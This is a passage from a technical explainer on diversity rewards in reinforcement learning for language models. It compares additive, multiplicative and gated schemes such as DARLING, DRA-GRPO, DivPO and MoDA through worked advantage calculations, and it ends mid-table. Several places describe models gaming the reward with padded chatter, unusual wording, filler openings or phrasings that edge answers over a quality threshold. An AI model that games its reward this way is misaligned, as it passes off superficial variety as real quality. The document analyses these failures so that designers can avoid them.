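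A method-A response in the six-response group could raise its reward from 0.6 towards 1 by adding a paragraph of chatter, without changing its method. Multiplying the rewards can't prevent this, because the response is still correct and its 4-grams are unusual. Restricting the bonus to correct answers stopped DIVER's responses from growing longer, but it wasn't enough when the bonus was based on 4-grams.

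The same 4-gram score did much less harm on instruction following. The model trained with it had an adjusted AlpacaEval score of 53.8%, close to DARLING's 55.2%, and did slightly better than DARLING on creative writing. But it produced only 3.59 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with DARLING's 5.49, so some of its variety was in wording rather than ideas.

### An offset in the quality score becomes a diversity bonus

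The comparisons that a reward model learns from determine the gaps between its scores but not their overall level, so adding the same constant c to every score gives an equally good reward model. Mean-centring removes this constant in the additive scheme, but not in the multiplicative one:

(r + c) × D = rD + cD

The extra term, cD, is an additive diversity bonus with weight c that every response gets, good or bad. Suppose a reward model gives the correct responses in the six-response group a score of 4 and the wrong ones a score of 3, keeping the 1-point gap between the checker's scores of 1 and 0.

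| Responses | Reward, c = 0 | Advantage, c = 0 | Reward, c = 3 | Advantage, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method A (three) | 0.6 | +0.133 | 2.4 | −0.467 |
| Correct, method B (one) | 1 | +0.533 | 4 | +1.133 |
| Wrong, all different (two) | 0 | −0.467 | 3 | +0.133 |

With the higher scores, training discourages the most common correct method and reinforces both mistakes. In this group, multiplying with an offset of c gives the same advantages as adding with λ = 1 + c. Method-A responses become less likely once c exceeds 0.67. A wrong response outranks them when c is above 1.5, and wrong responses become more likely when c is above 2.33.

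Li and colleagues chose multiplication to avoid the problem of mismatched scales, and it does. Doubling every quality score doubles every reward and leaves their order unchanged, whereas in a sum it would halve the influence of diversity relative to quality. But adding a constant to every quality score can change the order of the products, which it wouldn't do to sums. A designer who multiplies therefore replaces an arbitrary weight with an arbitrary zero point for the scores, which is easier to overlook because it doesn't appear in the formula as a weight does.

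Subtracting one fixed number from all the scores only partly fixes the problem. The level of the scores can also vary from prompt to prompt, because the comparisons are between responses to the same prompt. A reward model might give scores around 8 on one prompt and around 1 on another, which would make the hidden bonus eight times as large on the first.

This also complicates the comparison of adding with multiplying. If Athene-RM-8B's scores were well above zero and varied little within a group, DARLING's product acted mostly like an additive bonus. The experiment then compared two fairly similar schemes, which might be why the results were so close.

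### Negative scores reverse the incentive

When the quality score r is negative, a higher diversity score D makes the product more negative. If two equally poor responses have r = −2, the one with D = 0.4 receives −0.8, while the more unusual one, with D = 1, receives −2.

DS-GRPO deliberately punishes unusual mistakes, and its results suggest that this can help. But it relies on a checker to identify wrong responses. A reward model's zero doesn't separate good responses from bad ones, so on some prompts even the best response may have a negative score. Suppose the best response in a group has r = −1 and matches no other, so D = 1 and the product is −1. A worse response with r = −2 and D = 0.4 gets a higher product, −0.8. Training would then favour the response that is both worse and more common, the opposite of what the designer wanted.

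Centring the quality scores before multiplying removes the offset but makes every below-average score negative. In a group where all the responses are good, the slightly weaker ones would then lose more reward the more original they are. Mapping the scores to between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid prevents negative products, but someone still has to choose which score falls in the middle of the curve.

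DARLING's strong results on instruction following show that these problems are not always serious. The same formula could behave quite differently with another reward model, so a developer should at least check the range of scores before multiplying. These problems don't arise with a checker that gives only 1 or 0.

Extra rewards can bring back an offset even when there is a checker. Many maths training runs give a point for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. If the designer adds that point before multiplying by D, a wrong but well-formatted response has a positive quality score and earns a diversity bonus again. The designer can avoid this by multiplying only the correctness reward by D and adding the format point afterwards.

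### Common correct answers can lose probability

Even with a perfect checker, the product can give a correct answer a negative advantage. If four responses in the six-response group instead use method A, one uses method B and one is wrong, each method-A response differs from only two of the other five, so its D = 0.4. The products are 0.4 for each method-A response, 1 for method B and 0 for the wrong response, and the average over all six is 0.433. The advantages are therefore −0.033 for each method-A response, +0.567 for method B and −0.433 for the wrong response.

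This happens most easily when the model has nearly mastered the problem. Suppose a group of n contains one method-B response and w different mistakes, and all the rest use method A. The product discourages method A whenever

(1 + w)² < n − 1

With six or eight responses per prompt, that means groups with no mistakes or just one. With sixteen, it also includes groups with two.

Method A is meant to become somewhat less common, because if a model already answers correctly nearly every time, method B can gain share only by taking it from method A. In the group above, this exchange is harmless because training pushes the mistake down much more strongly than it does method A.

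A group without any mistakes is riskier. Suppose a model chooses directly between method A, method B and a wrong answer, with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and a group contains five method-A responses and one method-B response. The products are 0.2 for each method-A response and 1 for the method-B response, which gives advantages of −0.133 and +0.667. A small update with a step size of 0.1 lowers method A to 78.3% and raises method B to 11.2%. The wrong answer also rises, to 10.5%, because it did not appear in the group and so the update did not push it up or down. A quality reward alone would have changed nothing, since all six responses were correct.

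The trade-off is worse when the judge mislabels a response. If the sixth response only rewords method A but the judge labels it as new, the update rewards the rewording and discourages the ordinary solution. Judges that are right on 78% or 89% of pairs will sometimes make this mistake.

Adding the rewards with λ = 1 would also push down common answers in both of these groups, so the effect isn't specific to multiplication. But the additive scheme has a weight that can be lowered, which the plain product lacks. In the group with four method-A responses, any λ below 0.83 keeps method A's advantage positive.

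On prompts with a single correct answer, the product slows learning instead of reversing it. Suppose seven of eight responses give that answer and one is wrong. Each correct response differs from only one of the other seven, so its reward is 1/7 and its advantage is 0.018, compared with 0.125 under quality alone. The penalty for the wrong response also shrinks by a factor of seven, from 0.875 to 0.125. A model that keeps getting one answer in eight wrong therefore receives only a very weak signal to improve. GX-Chen and colleagues make the related objection that such products can rank a worse model above a nearly optimal one that lacks variety.

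### DRA-GRPO and dividing by similarity

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, reduce the reward of repetitive responses without ever reducing it to zero. A small embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how alike the responses are. The method then divides each reward by the response's total similarity to the group:

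new reward of response i = rᵢ / (sum of s(i, j) over all j, including i itself)

Here s(i, j) is the similarity between responses i and j, and each response has a similarity of 1 to itself. If an equivalence judge replaces the embeddings, s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so the divisor is the number of responses that match, counting the response itself. In the six-response group, each of the three method-A responses would earn 1/3 and the method-B response would earn 1. Each method would earn a total of 1, whereas DARLING's product gives method A a total of 1.8 and method B a total of 1.

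Chen and colleagues justify this with inverse propensity scoring, which corrects for uneven sampling by giving less weight to whatever turns up more often. If the model draws method A three times as often as method B, dividing A's weight by three undoes the imbalance. Their argument depends on the sum of similarities being a good estimate of how likely the model is to produce a response, but with only six responses per prompt, as in their experiments, that estimate can only be rough.

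The correction is much milder with real embeddings than in this example, because solutions to the same problem look alike. On hard maths problems, *ROAM-GRPO* reports average cosine distances of only about 0.05 to 0.07 between correct solutions from a GRPO-trained model. At a distance of 0.06, the similarities in a group of six add up to 1 + 5 × 0.94 = 5.7. A response twice as far from the others has a sum of 5.4, so its reward is only about 6% higher. This is only a rough estimate, because the two papers used different models and embeddings.

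In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 7,000 maths problems for 500 steps, which cost about $55. They report the average pass@1 on five tests, with and without their adjustment. They repeated the comparison with a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Model and algorithm | Without adjustment | With adjustment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 54.8% | 56.7% | +1.9 |
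| 1.5B, Dr. GRPO | 56.0% | 58.2% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GRPO | 73.4% | 74.3% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Dr. GRPO | 73.3% | 74.1% | +0.8 |

The average score rose in every comparison, and the small model still gained 1.5 and 1.6 points with a different embedding model. But these gains come from only a few problems. With GRPO, the small model's scores did not change on two of the five tests and rose by 0.2 points on a third. Almost all of its average gain came from a 6.7-point rise on AIME 2024, equal to two problems out of 30, and a 2.5-point rise on AMC 2023, equal to one problem out of 40.

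*ROAM-GRPO* criticizes Chen and colleagues for reporting only pass@1, which leaves it unclear whether the model solves more problems when it has several attempts. It also objects that their examples of diverse solutions differ largely in style and voice. This is true of their leading example, a problem about the sum of a sequence. One solution reads like someone thinking aloud and the other is more formal, but both split the sequence into the same blocks and use the same formula. The criticism is less fair to another example, where one response tries possible divisors and the other derives the answer by factoring 2016. An embedding can't reliably distinguish these two cases, so the adjustment may reward a change of tone as readily as a change of method.

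DRA-GRPO also has an offset inside a product. Its quality reward adds a length-dependent correctness score, weighted 2, to a format score, weighted 1. The published code multiplies this sum by the diversity factor, so a wrong response with the right format still earns a reward that grows with its originality. The harm is probably small because the diversity factor varies so little. The two correct solutions to the sequence problem scored 2.78 and 2.86 before the diversity adjustment, far above the single point for format.

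### Keeping the diversity factor away from zero

Both the slow learning on single-answer prompts and the push against common methods come from a diversity factor that can fall to zero. Multiplying by more factors makes a zero reward more likely. *Creative Priming* (2026) includes a baseline called DGRPO that multiplies quality by diversity, and sometimes by a third term for how far a response is from a set of reference answers. A response that scores zero on any of these factors gets zero reward.

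*SCOPE-RL* (2026) deals with this problem in a reward for the quality of reasoning steps. It multiplies by factors of the form 1 − λx, where x is the share of steps with a particular flaw and λ is less than 1, so that no single flaw can cancel the whole reward. The same idea works for diversity, with 1 − D as the flaw:

total reward = r × (1 − λ(1 − D))

At λ = 1 this is the plain product, and at λ = 0 it is quality alone. In the group with four method-A responses, λ = 0.5 gives each of them a reward of 0.7 and an advantage of +0.067 instead of −0.033. Method B still gets a much higher advantage, +0.367, and the penalty for the mistake grows from 0.433 to 0.633.

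With a checker, this bounded product is a rescaled gated scheme. A correct response gets a fixed 1 − λ plus a bonus of λD, and a wrong one gets 0. With a reward model, the product no longer works as a gate, because an offset of c in the scores adds a bonus of cλD to every response, including bad ones.

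## What does a quality gate do, and where should the threshold sit?

The gated scheme gives the diversity bonus only to responses that pass a quality test. When a checker supplies the test, a right answer earns 1 + λD and a wrong one earns 0, which is the same as

r × (1 + λD)

This is a product with a floor, since even the most common right answer gets a reward of at least 1. It therefore scores at least one point more than any wrong answer, whatever the value of λ. DIVER and ExTra both limit their bonuses to right answers in this way.

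The table shows the six-response group at λ = 1, with the earlier results for comparison.

| Responses | Gated reward | Advantage, gated | Advantage, adding | Advantage, quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method A (three) | 1.6 | +0.467 | +0.133 | +0.333 |
| Correct, method B (one) | 2 | +0.867 | +0.533 | +0.333 |
| Wrong, all different (two) | 0 | −1.133 | −0.467 | −0.667 |

With the gate, correct responses earn the same as in the additive scheme, and only the wrong ones lose their bonus. Adding and multiplying both weakened the penalty for a mistake in this group, but the gate makes it larger than under quality alone. However, the gate needs a higher λ to correct the imbalance between the two methods. Method A still receives a total of +1.4 and method B receives +0.867, and the totals only become equal at λ = 5. A designer with a checker can use a weight that high because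 raising λ never increases the reward for a wrong answer.

The floor also helps keep common correct answers from losing probability. In the group with four method-A responses, one method-B response and one mistake, the plain product gave each method-A response an advantage of −0.033. With the gate, the rewards for method A, method B and the mistake are 1.4, 2 and 0, and their advantages are +0.133, +0.733 and −1.267. Method A would lose probability only if λ exceeded 5. On a prompt with a single right answer, where seven of eight responses are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of −1, compared with −0.125 under the product, so the model still gets a strong signal to fix its remaining mistakes.

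A group without mistakes gets no such protection. Every response receives the same floor of 1, which mean-centring removes, so at λ = 1 the advantages are the same as with the plain product. The gate also depends on the checker being right. If the checker accepts a strange wrong answer, that answer may earn 1 + λ, the highest reward in the group.

### A threshold on a short scale

When quality is graded, someone has to choose τ, the quality score at which the diversity bonus begins. If τ is so low that every output passes, the result is the additive scheme, and if it is so high that none pass, the model trains on quality alone.

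*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* has a fairly easy choice to make, because its quality score, based on three pass-or-fail checks, takes only five values. The method, DivLM, is a hard gate with λ = 1:

- Below τ, the reward is the quality score.
- At τ or above, the reward is the quality score plus D.

The researchers ruled out any τ of 1/3 or less, which would let a story fail two of the three checks. They tried 2/3 and 1, and kept 2/3 because it gave a higher combined reward on validation prompts.

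Above the threshold the two scores are added, so diversity can still outweigh quality. A story that fails one check but has a D of 0.9 earns 1.57, while a story that passes all three with a D of 0.5 earns 1.5. Little of this trade-off appeared in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average of four quality measures rose from 0.922 to 0.990, and the average diversity reward rose from 0.378 to 0.705. Three people rated sets of stories for 30 prompts. They gave DivLM higher marks for diversity than two rival methods, and its quality marks matched those of the better rival.

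Much of the extra variety, though, came from training the model on 18 million tokens of fiction before reinforcement learning. Without this step, the diversity reward reached only 0.447. The researchers didn't train a version with an ungated sum, so it's hard to tell how much the gate itself contributed.

If a gate is too strict for the model, the model may get no sustained training in diversity. The fiction training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, and the researchers repaired this by adding back part of the difference between the instruction-tuned model and the raw one. When they added back 40% or less, the stories either never reached the threshold or failed to stay above it. When they added back 50% to 90%, the stories crossed the threshold and stayed above it. The paper describes the gate as a curriculum in which the model learns quality first and variety second, but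 the model only starts learning variety if its stories can reach the threshold. A developer could check this before training by measuring what share of the starting model's responses pass the gate.

### A threshold relative to the other responses

A reward model's scores run higher on some prompts than on others, so a fixed threshold τ would be strict for some prompts and lax for others. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by setting the threshold from the range of scores in each pool of responses.

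Their method, DivPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by making the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO commonly pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO selects the pair differently:

1. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Responses within a set percentage, ρ, of the top of the score range form the chosen set. Those within ρ of the bottom form the rejected set.
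3. The most diverse response in the chosen set becomes the chosen response, and the least diverse in the rejected set becomes the rejected one.

If the scores run from 2 to 12 and ρ is 20%, the chosen response must score at least 10 and the rejected one at most 4. At ρ = 0% the method is ordinary DPO, and at 50% every response is eligible for one set or the other. The method uses diversity only to pick which of the nearly best responses to learn from and which of the nearly worst to move away from, so it needs no λ to weight diversity in a sum.

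In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to generate a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a strict format. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Online DivPO, which generates new responses as the model changes, produced attributes up to 45.6% more diverse than those from online DPO. We can learn little about the threshold from this result, because every validly formatted answer had a quality reward of 1. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore used all the valid answers as both the chosen and the rejected set. Choosing by diversity alone would not have discouraged invalid answers, so they added pairs of one valid and one invalid answer.

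A relative threshold always lets some responses through. If all the responses to a prompt are poor, DivPO still chooses one of the least poor and trains the model towards it. If they are all good, it still rejects a common one, even though that response is acceptable.

### MoDA's threshold from the starting model

MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, compares each response with what the model could do before training. The frozen starting model first writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The threshold for that prompt is

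τ = lowest + α × (highest − mean)

where lowest, highest and mean refer to the five scores, and α sets how far the threshold sits above the worst one. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, then τ is 3.5, and four of the five would pass. The gate therefore asks a response to be roughly as good as the starting model's weaker efforts.

During training, response i with score sᵢ receives

rᵢ = μ tanh((sᵢ − τ) / σ) + λgᵢdᵢ + penalties

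The first term is the quality reward. In it, tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, μ sets the largest possible reward, and σ is a multiple of the gap between the mean and lowest reference scores. In the second term, gᵢ is 1 if sᵢ is at least τ and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is the diversity score. When a response fails the gate, the model still learns from the quality term.

Unlike the plain product, this design is unaffected by a constant offset in the quality scores. Adding 3 to every score also adds 3 to τ, so neither the gate nor the quality term changes. Doubling every score has almost no effect either, because σ doubles too.

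The threshold depends on the lowest reference score, so one bad reference response can make the gate too lenient. Suppose four reference responses score 5 and the fifth scores −10. With α = 0.5, τ falls to −8.5. The method computes the threshold only once, so almost anything would pass on that prompt throughout training. Using a larger reference sample and a low percentile instead of the minimum would probably make the gate steadier.

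MoDA uses embeddings to measure the distance to the nearest other response:

dᵢ = smallest value, over all other responses j, of (1 − cosine similarity of i and j) / 2

This score doesn't depend on how many near-copies there are. With an equivalence judge, every response in a group of four method-A and two method-B responses would score 0, so the bonus would no longer favour the rarer method. Embeddings reduce the problem, since the distance between two differently worded solutions is rarely exactly 0.

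The penalties cover excessive length, a language that doesn't match the prompt, and formatting faults. They target the superficial differences that Li and colleagues saw when they rewarded unusual 4-grams. A quality gate doesn't catch these if the reward model scores them highly. The researchers' reward model tended to give wordy responses higher scores, and another model they trained, GLM-4-9B, learned to open answers with useless phrases such as "As a model". Removing those openings afterwards raised its quality score on NoveltyBench by about 20%. GLM-4-9B also mixed languages so badly that they had to increase the language penalty sharply.

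MoDA also has a feature unrelated to the gate. Each of the six responses in a group follows a different system instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no meaning at first, but a response receives a higher reward if it differs from those of the other roles. After training, a user can cycle through the roles to get a varied set of responses, or leave them out to get one ordinary response.

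### Results and baselines

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 prompts, four fifths of them general instructions and the rest open-ended questions. They also trained models with DivPO and two versions of DARLING, one on MoDA's prompts and the other on WildChat prompts, as in the original DARLING recipe. In the table, capability is average accuracy on seven standard tests of maths, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, with a single attempt. Distance is the average cosine distance between responses to the same open-ended prompt. All figures are for the model with its optional thinking step turned off.

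| Model | Average capability | Distance between responses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.9% | 0.132 |
| DARLING, MoDA's prompts | 57.9% | 0.203 |
| DARLING, WildChat prompts | 62.7% | 0.185 |
| DivPO | 66.2% | 0.274 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 0.482 |

Both methods with a threshold do better on both measures than multiplying the quality and diversity rewards. Training with DARLING on MoDA's prompts reduced accuracy on several basic skills, including grade-school maths (from 84.5% to 63.5%) and following explicit instructions (from 78.4% to 53.0%).

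Multiplication may not be the cause. Li and colleagues reported quality gains from DARLING, though on different tests and with a different reward model. MoDA's developers trained all the baselines themselves, and developers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. MoDA also differs from DARLING in its roles, penalties and diversity measure, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication.

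MoDA's average capability gain over the untrained model is also uneven, with about five sixths of it coming from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. The TruthfulQA score rose from 22.2% to 57.9%, but the untrained model scored 64.9% when allowed to think first, so training may partly have improved how the model answers such questions. Scores rose by only 2.2 points on grade-school maths and fell slightly on general knowledge and instruction following.

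More seriously, the researchers measured MoDA's capability without the roles and its diversity with them, but the table puts both results in one row. A model that answered sensibly without roles and wrote nonsense with them would still look excellent. MoDA's results with thinking turned on give some reason to worry about this. Its capability without roles was 76.8%, slightly above the untrained model's 75.8%. With roles, the distance between responses was 0.909, which is close to that of unrelated texts, and quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. With thinking turned off, quality on the same test rose from 4.58 to 5.47.

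### Removing the gate

The ablations test capability in both modes, which makes them more informative about the gate.

| Version | Capability without roles | Capability with roles | Distance between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given roles | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Adding, λ = 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
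| Adding, λ = 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Adding, λ = 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, one role only | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With a weight of 10 or 100, the additive versions collapsed to an accuracy near 5% when given a role. That is far below what guessing would earn on the multiple-choice tests, so most of the outputs can't have been usable answers. Training on diversity alone had much the same result. MoDA also uses λ = 100, so its closest match is the additive version at 100. When given roles, gated MoDA scored 71.6% on capability, and the additive version scored 5.4%.

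This is good evidence that a gate lets training tolerate a heavy diversity weight, but weaker evidence that it beats a sum with a well-chosen weight. At λ = 1, adding reached 68.0% with roles and a distance of 0.204, not very far behind MoDA, and the researchers tried no weight between 1 and 10. They describe the additive versions only as a weighted sum of quality and diversity, so these may have lacked MoDA's penalties as well as its gate.

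The roles seem to matter less than the gate, since a gated version with one role for all six responses kept most of the gains. The numbers warrant some caution because MoDA's distance is 0.257 in the ablation and 0.482 in the main results. The ablation models trained for two epochs (passes through the data) instead of four. That may explain the difference, but the capability score without roles is 73.2% in both places. At 0.257, MoDA's responses would be slightly less varied than DivPO's.

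### The jump at the boundary

A hard gate turns a tiny difference in quality into a large difference in reward. Suppose six stories are equally original, with D = 0.6, λ = 1 and a quality threshold of 1. Three score 0.99 for quality and three score 1.01. Training on quality alone would give them advantages of −0.01 and +0.01. The gate makes their rewards 0.99 and 1.61, and their advantages −0.31 and +0.31. If the reward model's error is larger than 0.02, as it surely is in practice, the update reinforces three stories and discourages three for no good reason.

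The reward jumps by λD at the threshold, so the jump is largest for the most unusual responses. Reward models probably judge these least reliably, because they were trained on few comparisons like them. MoDA sets λ = 100, so a distance of only 0.05 to the nearest response adds 5 points at the threshold, where the quality term is 0. Unless μ is several points, the quality term can have little effect on how the responses that pass are ranked.

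Over many samples, some of this noise averages out. A response whose true quality is exactly at the threshold passes about half the time, so it earns about half the bonus on average. But in each update it gets either the full bonus or none, which adds noise to training. The reward model's errors are also partly systematic, so the model being trained can learn phrasings that raise a mediocre answer's score just above the threshold.

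A threshold fixed before training becomes easier to clear as the model improves. Once nearly every response clears it, the gate has no further effect, and the reward is a sum of quality and diversity. In MoDA, tanh has also flattened by then, so extra quality adds very little reward. Recomputing τ from recent responses would keep the gate active, but it would also lower the threshold whenever the model got worse, as already happens with DivPO's relative threshold.

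### Soft gates

A soft gate replaces the pass-or-fail test with a smooth curve. *Creative Priming* uses one in DGRPO (Diversified GRPO), a baseline for its own method of training a separate model to write hints. The reward is Q × D, where D is the average cosine distance from the rest of the group and

Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − τ) / h))

Here s is the reward model's score, and h sets how gradually the gate opens. With the published values of τ = −5 and h = 1, a score of −7 gives Q = 0.12, a score of −5 gives 0.5 and a score of −3 gives 0.88. A small error in a score near the threshold now changes the reward only slightly.

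The curve is nearly flat at higher scores. A response scoring 0 already has Q = 0.993, so raising its score to 10 would increase its reward by less than 1%. A response scoring 0 with D = 0.21 therefore earns more than one scoring 10 with D = 0.20. DGRPO, unlike MoDA, has no separate quality term to prevent this.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DGRPO and with DARLING, then sampled 64 responses to each of NoveltyBench's 100 prompts. Another language model scored quality out of 100. Some versions also used the third factor, distance from the starting model's answers.

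| Model | Quality | Diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.5 | 12.3 | 18.1 |
| DGRPO | 87.5 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| DARLING | 93.6 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| DGRPO, third factor | 77.3 | 34.0 | 33.4 |
| DARLING, third factor | 88.4 | 18.0 | 28.1 |

DGRPO doubled the number of distinct answers for a loss of three points in quality, which many users would accept. Adding the third factor lowered quality much further and also reduced the number of distinct answers. Increasing the group size from eight to 64 responses per prompt lowered quality to 69.1 and distinct answers to 24.5. One would expect this when several factors reward unusualness and the quality factor hardly changes above the threshold. DGRPO's answers also tended to become terse, and one described a time traveller's first impression in a single line.

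DARLING used the raw reward-model score here, which may explain why it added so little variety. A threshold of −5 implies that acceptable responses often have negative scores, and multiplying a negative score by diversity gives more original responses lower rewards. The cause could also be that DARLING used a different diversity measure or trained for ten epochs instead of two.

A soft gate could keep the quality term and the floor by applying Q only to the diversity bonus, for a total reward of s + λQD. The designer would have to choose h as well as τ. A very small h brings back the jump, and a very large one gives poor responses nearly as much of the bonus as good ones.

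### Constraining average quality

An older approach sets a floor for the model's average performance instead of testing every response. Zahavy and colleagues (2022) developed it for reinforcement-learning agents in general, in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*. DOMiNO trains several policies (rules for choosing actions) at once. The first is trained only to maximise the task reward. Each of the others is trained to behave differently from the rest while keeping its average task reward to at least α times the first policy's. If the first policy averages 80 points and α is 0.9, every other policy must average at least 72.

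The algorithm enforces this by adjusting the balance between the two rewards during training. Each policy receives

w × task reward + (1 − w) × diversity reward

where w starts at 0.5. As *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) explains in its account of the method, the balance shifts towards the task reward when a policy falls short of the floor and towards diversity when it is above it. The weight w comes from a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for turning a constraint into an adjustable price. Zahavy and colleagues pass the multiplier through a sigmoid to keep w between 0 and 1, because an unlimited multiplier could make the task reward so large that learning became unstable.

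The designer now sets α, the share of the best performance that every policy must keep, instead of guessing λ, and α is much easier to reason about. The algorithm would automatically raise the weight on diversity for prompt sets where diversity does little harm to accuracy, and lower it where the harm is greater.

For maths and code, however, a floor on the average loses the main advantage of a gate, which is that wrong answers earn no diversity reward. At any moment the reward is still a weighted sum, so unusual mistakes still earn one. A model that could be right 80% of the time can fall to 72%, giving original wrong answers in the other 8% of cases, without breaking the constraint.

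The formula also assumes that the first policy's average reward is positive. If its reward-model scores average −10, an α of 0.9 would set the floor at −9, which is higher than the best policy can reach. The other policies would then put more and more weight on quality and never start optimizing for diversity. Setting the floor a fixed distance below the starting model's average score would avoid this, but the designer would have to decide how many reward-model points the extra variety is worth.

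## How does normalising within the group change the weight of diversity?

Most of the advantages worked out so far are only mean-centred. Standard GRPO then divides them by the group's standard deviation. This keeps their order and relative size within the group, but it gives every group the same spread and so changes how much each group counts relative to the others. If all the responses in a group have the same quality, they differ only in diversity, and the division scales those differences up to the same spread as in any other group.

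Suppose every response in a group has the same quality reward. Under the additive scheme, a response's reward differs from the average by λ(Dᵢ − mean(D)), and the standard deviation of the rewards is λ × std(D). The advantage is therefore

Aᵢ = λ(Dᵢ − mean(D)) / (λ × std(D)) = (Dᵢ − mean(D)) / std(D)

The weight λ cancels, so a weight of 0.001 has the same effect as a weight of 10.

### Four wrong responses, then four correct ones

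Suppose a group has four wrong responses, and three make the same mistake while the fourth makes a different one. Each matching response differs from one of the other three responses, so its D is 1/3. The fourth differs from all three, so its D is 1. Under the additive scheme, the three matching responses each get a reward of λ/3 and the fourth gets λ. The mean reward is λ/2 and the standard deviation (dividing by n) is 0.289λ. For any positive λ, the advantages are therefore −0.58 for each matching response and +1.73 for the fourth.

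A quality reward alone would give the same advantages to a group with one correct response and three wrong ones. The update therefore reinforces an unusual mistake as strongly as it would reinforce a group's only correct response.

Multiplying and gating both avoid this, because all four rewards are then 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

If all four responses are correct, with three using method A and one using method B, the diversity scores are the same as before. Under both the additive and gated schemes, the reward is 1 + λ/3 for each method-A response and 1 + λ for the method-B response. Under the multiplicative scheme, the rewards are 1/3 and 1. After division by the spread, all three schemes give −0.58 to each method-A response and +1.73 to the method-B response.

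A small λ prevents this only while the group contains a mistake. With the gated scheme and λ = 0.1, replacing one of the three method-A responses with a wrong answer changes the advantage of the other two from −0.58 to +0.55. Whether training encourages or discourages the common method therefore depends on whether one of the four responses is wrong.

Many implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *C-MORAL* (2026), a method for modifying molecules, does this. The constant does little to prevent the problem. With ε = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, it shrinks the advantages in these groups by less than half a per cent.

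A reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores, so the cancellation is partial. In the four-response example, diversity contributes a spread of 0.029 at λ = 0.1. If the quality scores vary by much less than that, diversity mostly determines the update.

### What this means for hard and easy prompts

Groups whose responses are all of equal quality are common on both very hard and very easy problems. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain no correct response. If it solves the problem 95% of the time, 66% of its groups contain no incorrect response. Hu and colleagues compared ExTra with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong and samples again. DAPO had to generate 3.05 batches for each one it used, which suggests that it discarded up to two thirds of the groups for this reason.

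When quality is the only reward, groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong have no effect on training. With a diversity reward they do, and dividing by the group's spread gives them the same weight as groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. On very hard prompts, the additive scheme trains the model to vary its mistakes. On very easy prompts, all three schemes make the usual correct answer less likely and a rarer correct answer more likely.

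The second effect is partly what the designer wants, but its strength is a problem. When seven of eight correct responses match, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. If the equivalence judge mistakes a rewording for a new method, the rewording gets the same advantage. This doesn't happen when a prompt has one right answer and the judge is perfect, because all the correct responses have a D of 0 and the group has no spread.

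The cancellation may also explain why DIVER failed when it rewarded diversity in wrong responses, even at a weight of only 0.1. If DIVER kept GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, the low weight did not reduce the diversity reward's effect on problems where all eight responses were wrong. Reducing the weight during training would not have helped on those problems either.

### What does a signal from wrong answers teach?

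Adding the two rewards keeps a learning signal on the hardest prompts, which is the best argument for it. If the model keeps repeating one mistake, multiplying and gating do nothing to stop it, but an added bonus for differing from that mistake at least makes it try something else.

The signal exists, but it contains no information about which response was closer to correct. A nearly complete proof and a page of nonsense earn the same bonus if they are equally far from the other responses.

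Suppose the model gives one mistake 70% of the time, a second mistake 20%, the right answer 1% and various other mistakes 9%. A group contains the first mistake three times and the second once. With additive rewards, division by the spread and the same step size of 0.1 as before, the first mistake falls to 63.5% and the second rises to 25.7%. The right answer rises to 1.08%, but only because the first mistake has become less likely.

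Most of the lost probability therefore goes to the other mistake that appeared in the group. The chance that the next group of eight contains a right answer rises from 7.7% to 8.3%. Repeated updates would also discourage the second mistake once it became common, and so spread the model's errors more evenly. This could help on a prompt with only a few plausible answers, where the right one would soon appear, but on a maths problem with thousands of ways to go wrong, most of the probability would go to other mistakes.

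Real models also use the same parameters for every prompt, so training a model to give unusual answers to problems it can't solve may change how it answers the ones it can.

All-wrong groups can be useful without rewarding unusual mistakes. ExTra selects from the failed solutions the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty, measured by the average entropy of its next-token choices. In a later batch, the model continues from that point and is rewarded only for reaching a correct answer. Without a novelty bonus, this method raised average pass@1 by 0.9 points compared with GRPO but lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points.

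### Where the diversity score can enter

The cancellation depends on where the diversity score enters the calculation. The table gives the advantages for the same two groups of four at λ = 0.1. In each cell, the first number applies to each of the three matching responses and the second to the different one.

| How diversity enters | Four wrong responses | Four correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, then spread division | −0.58, +1.73 | −0.58, +1.73 |
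| Gated, then spread division | 0, 0 | −0.58, +1.73 |
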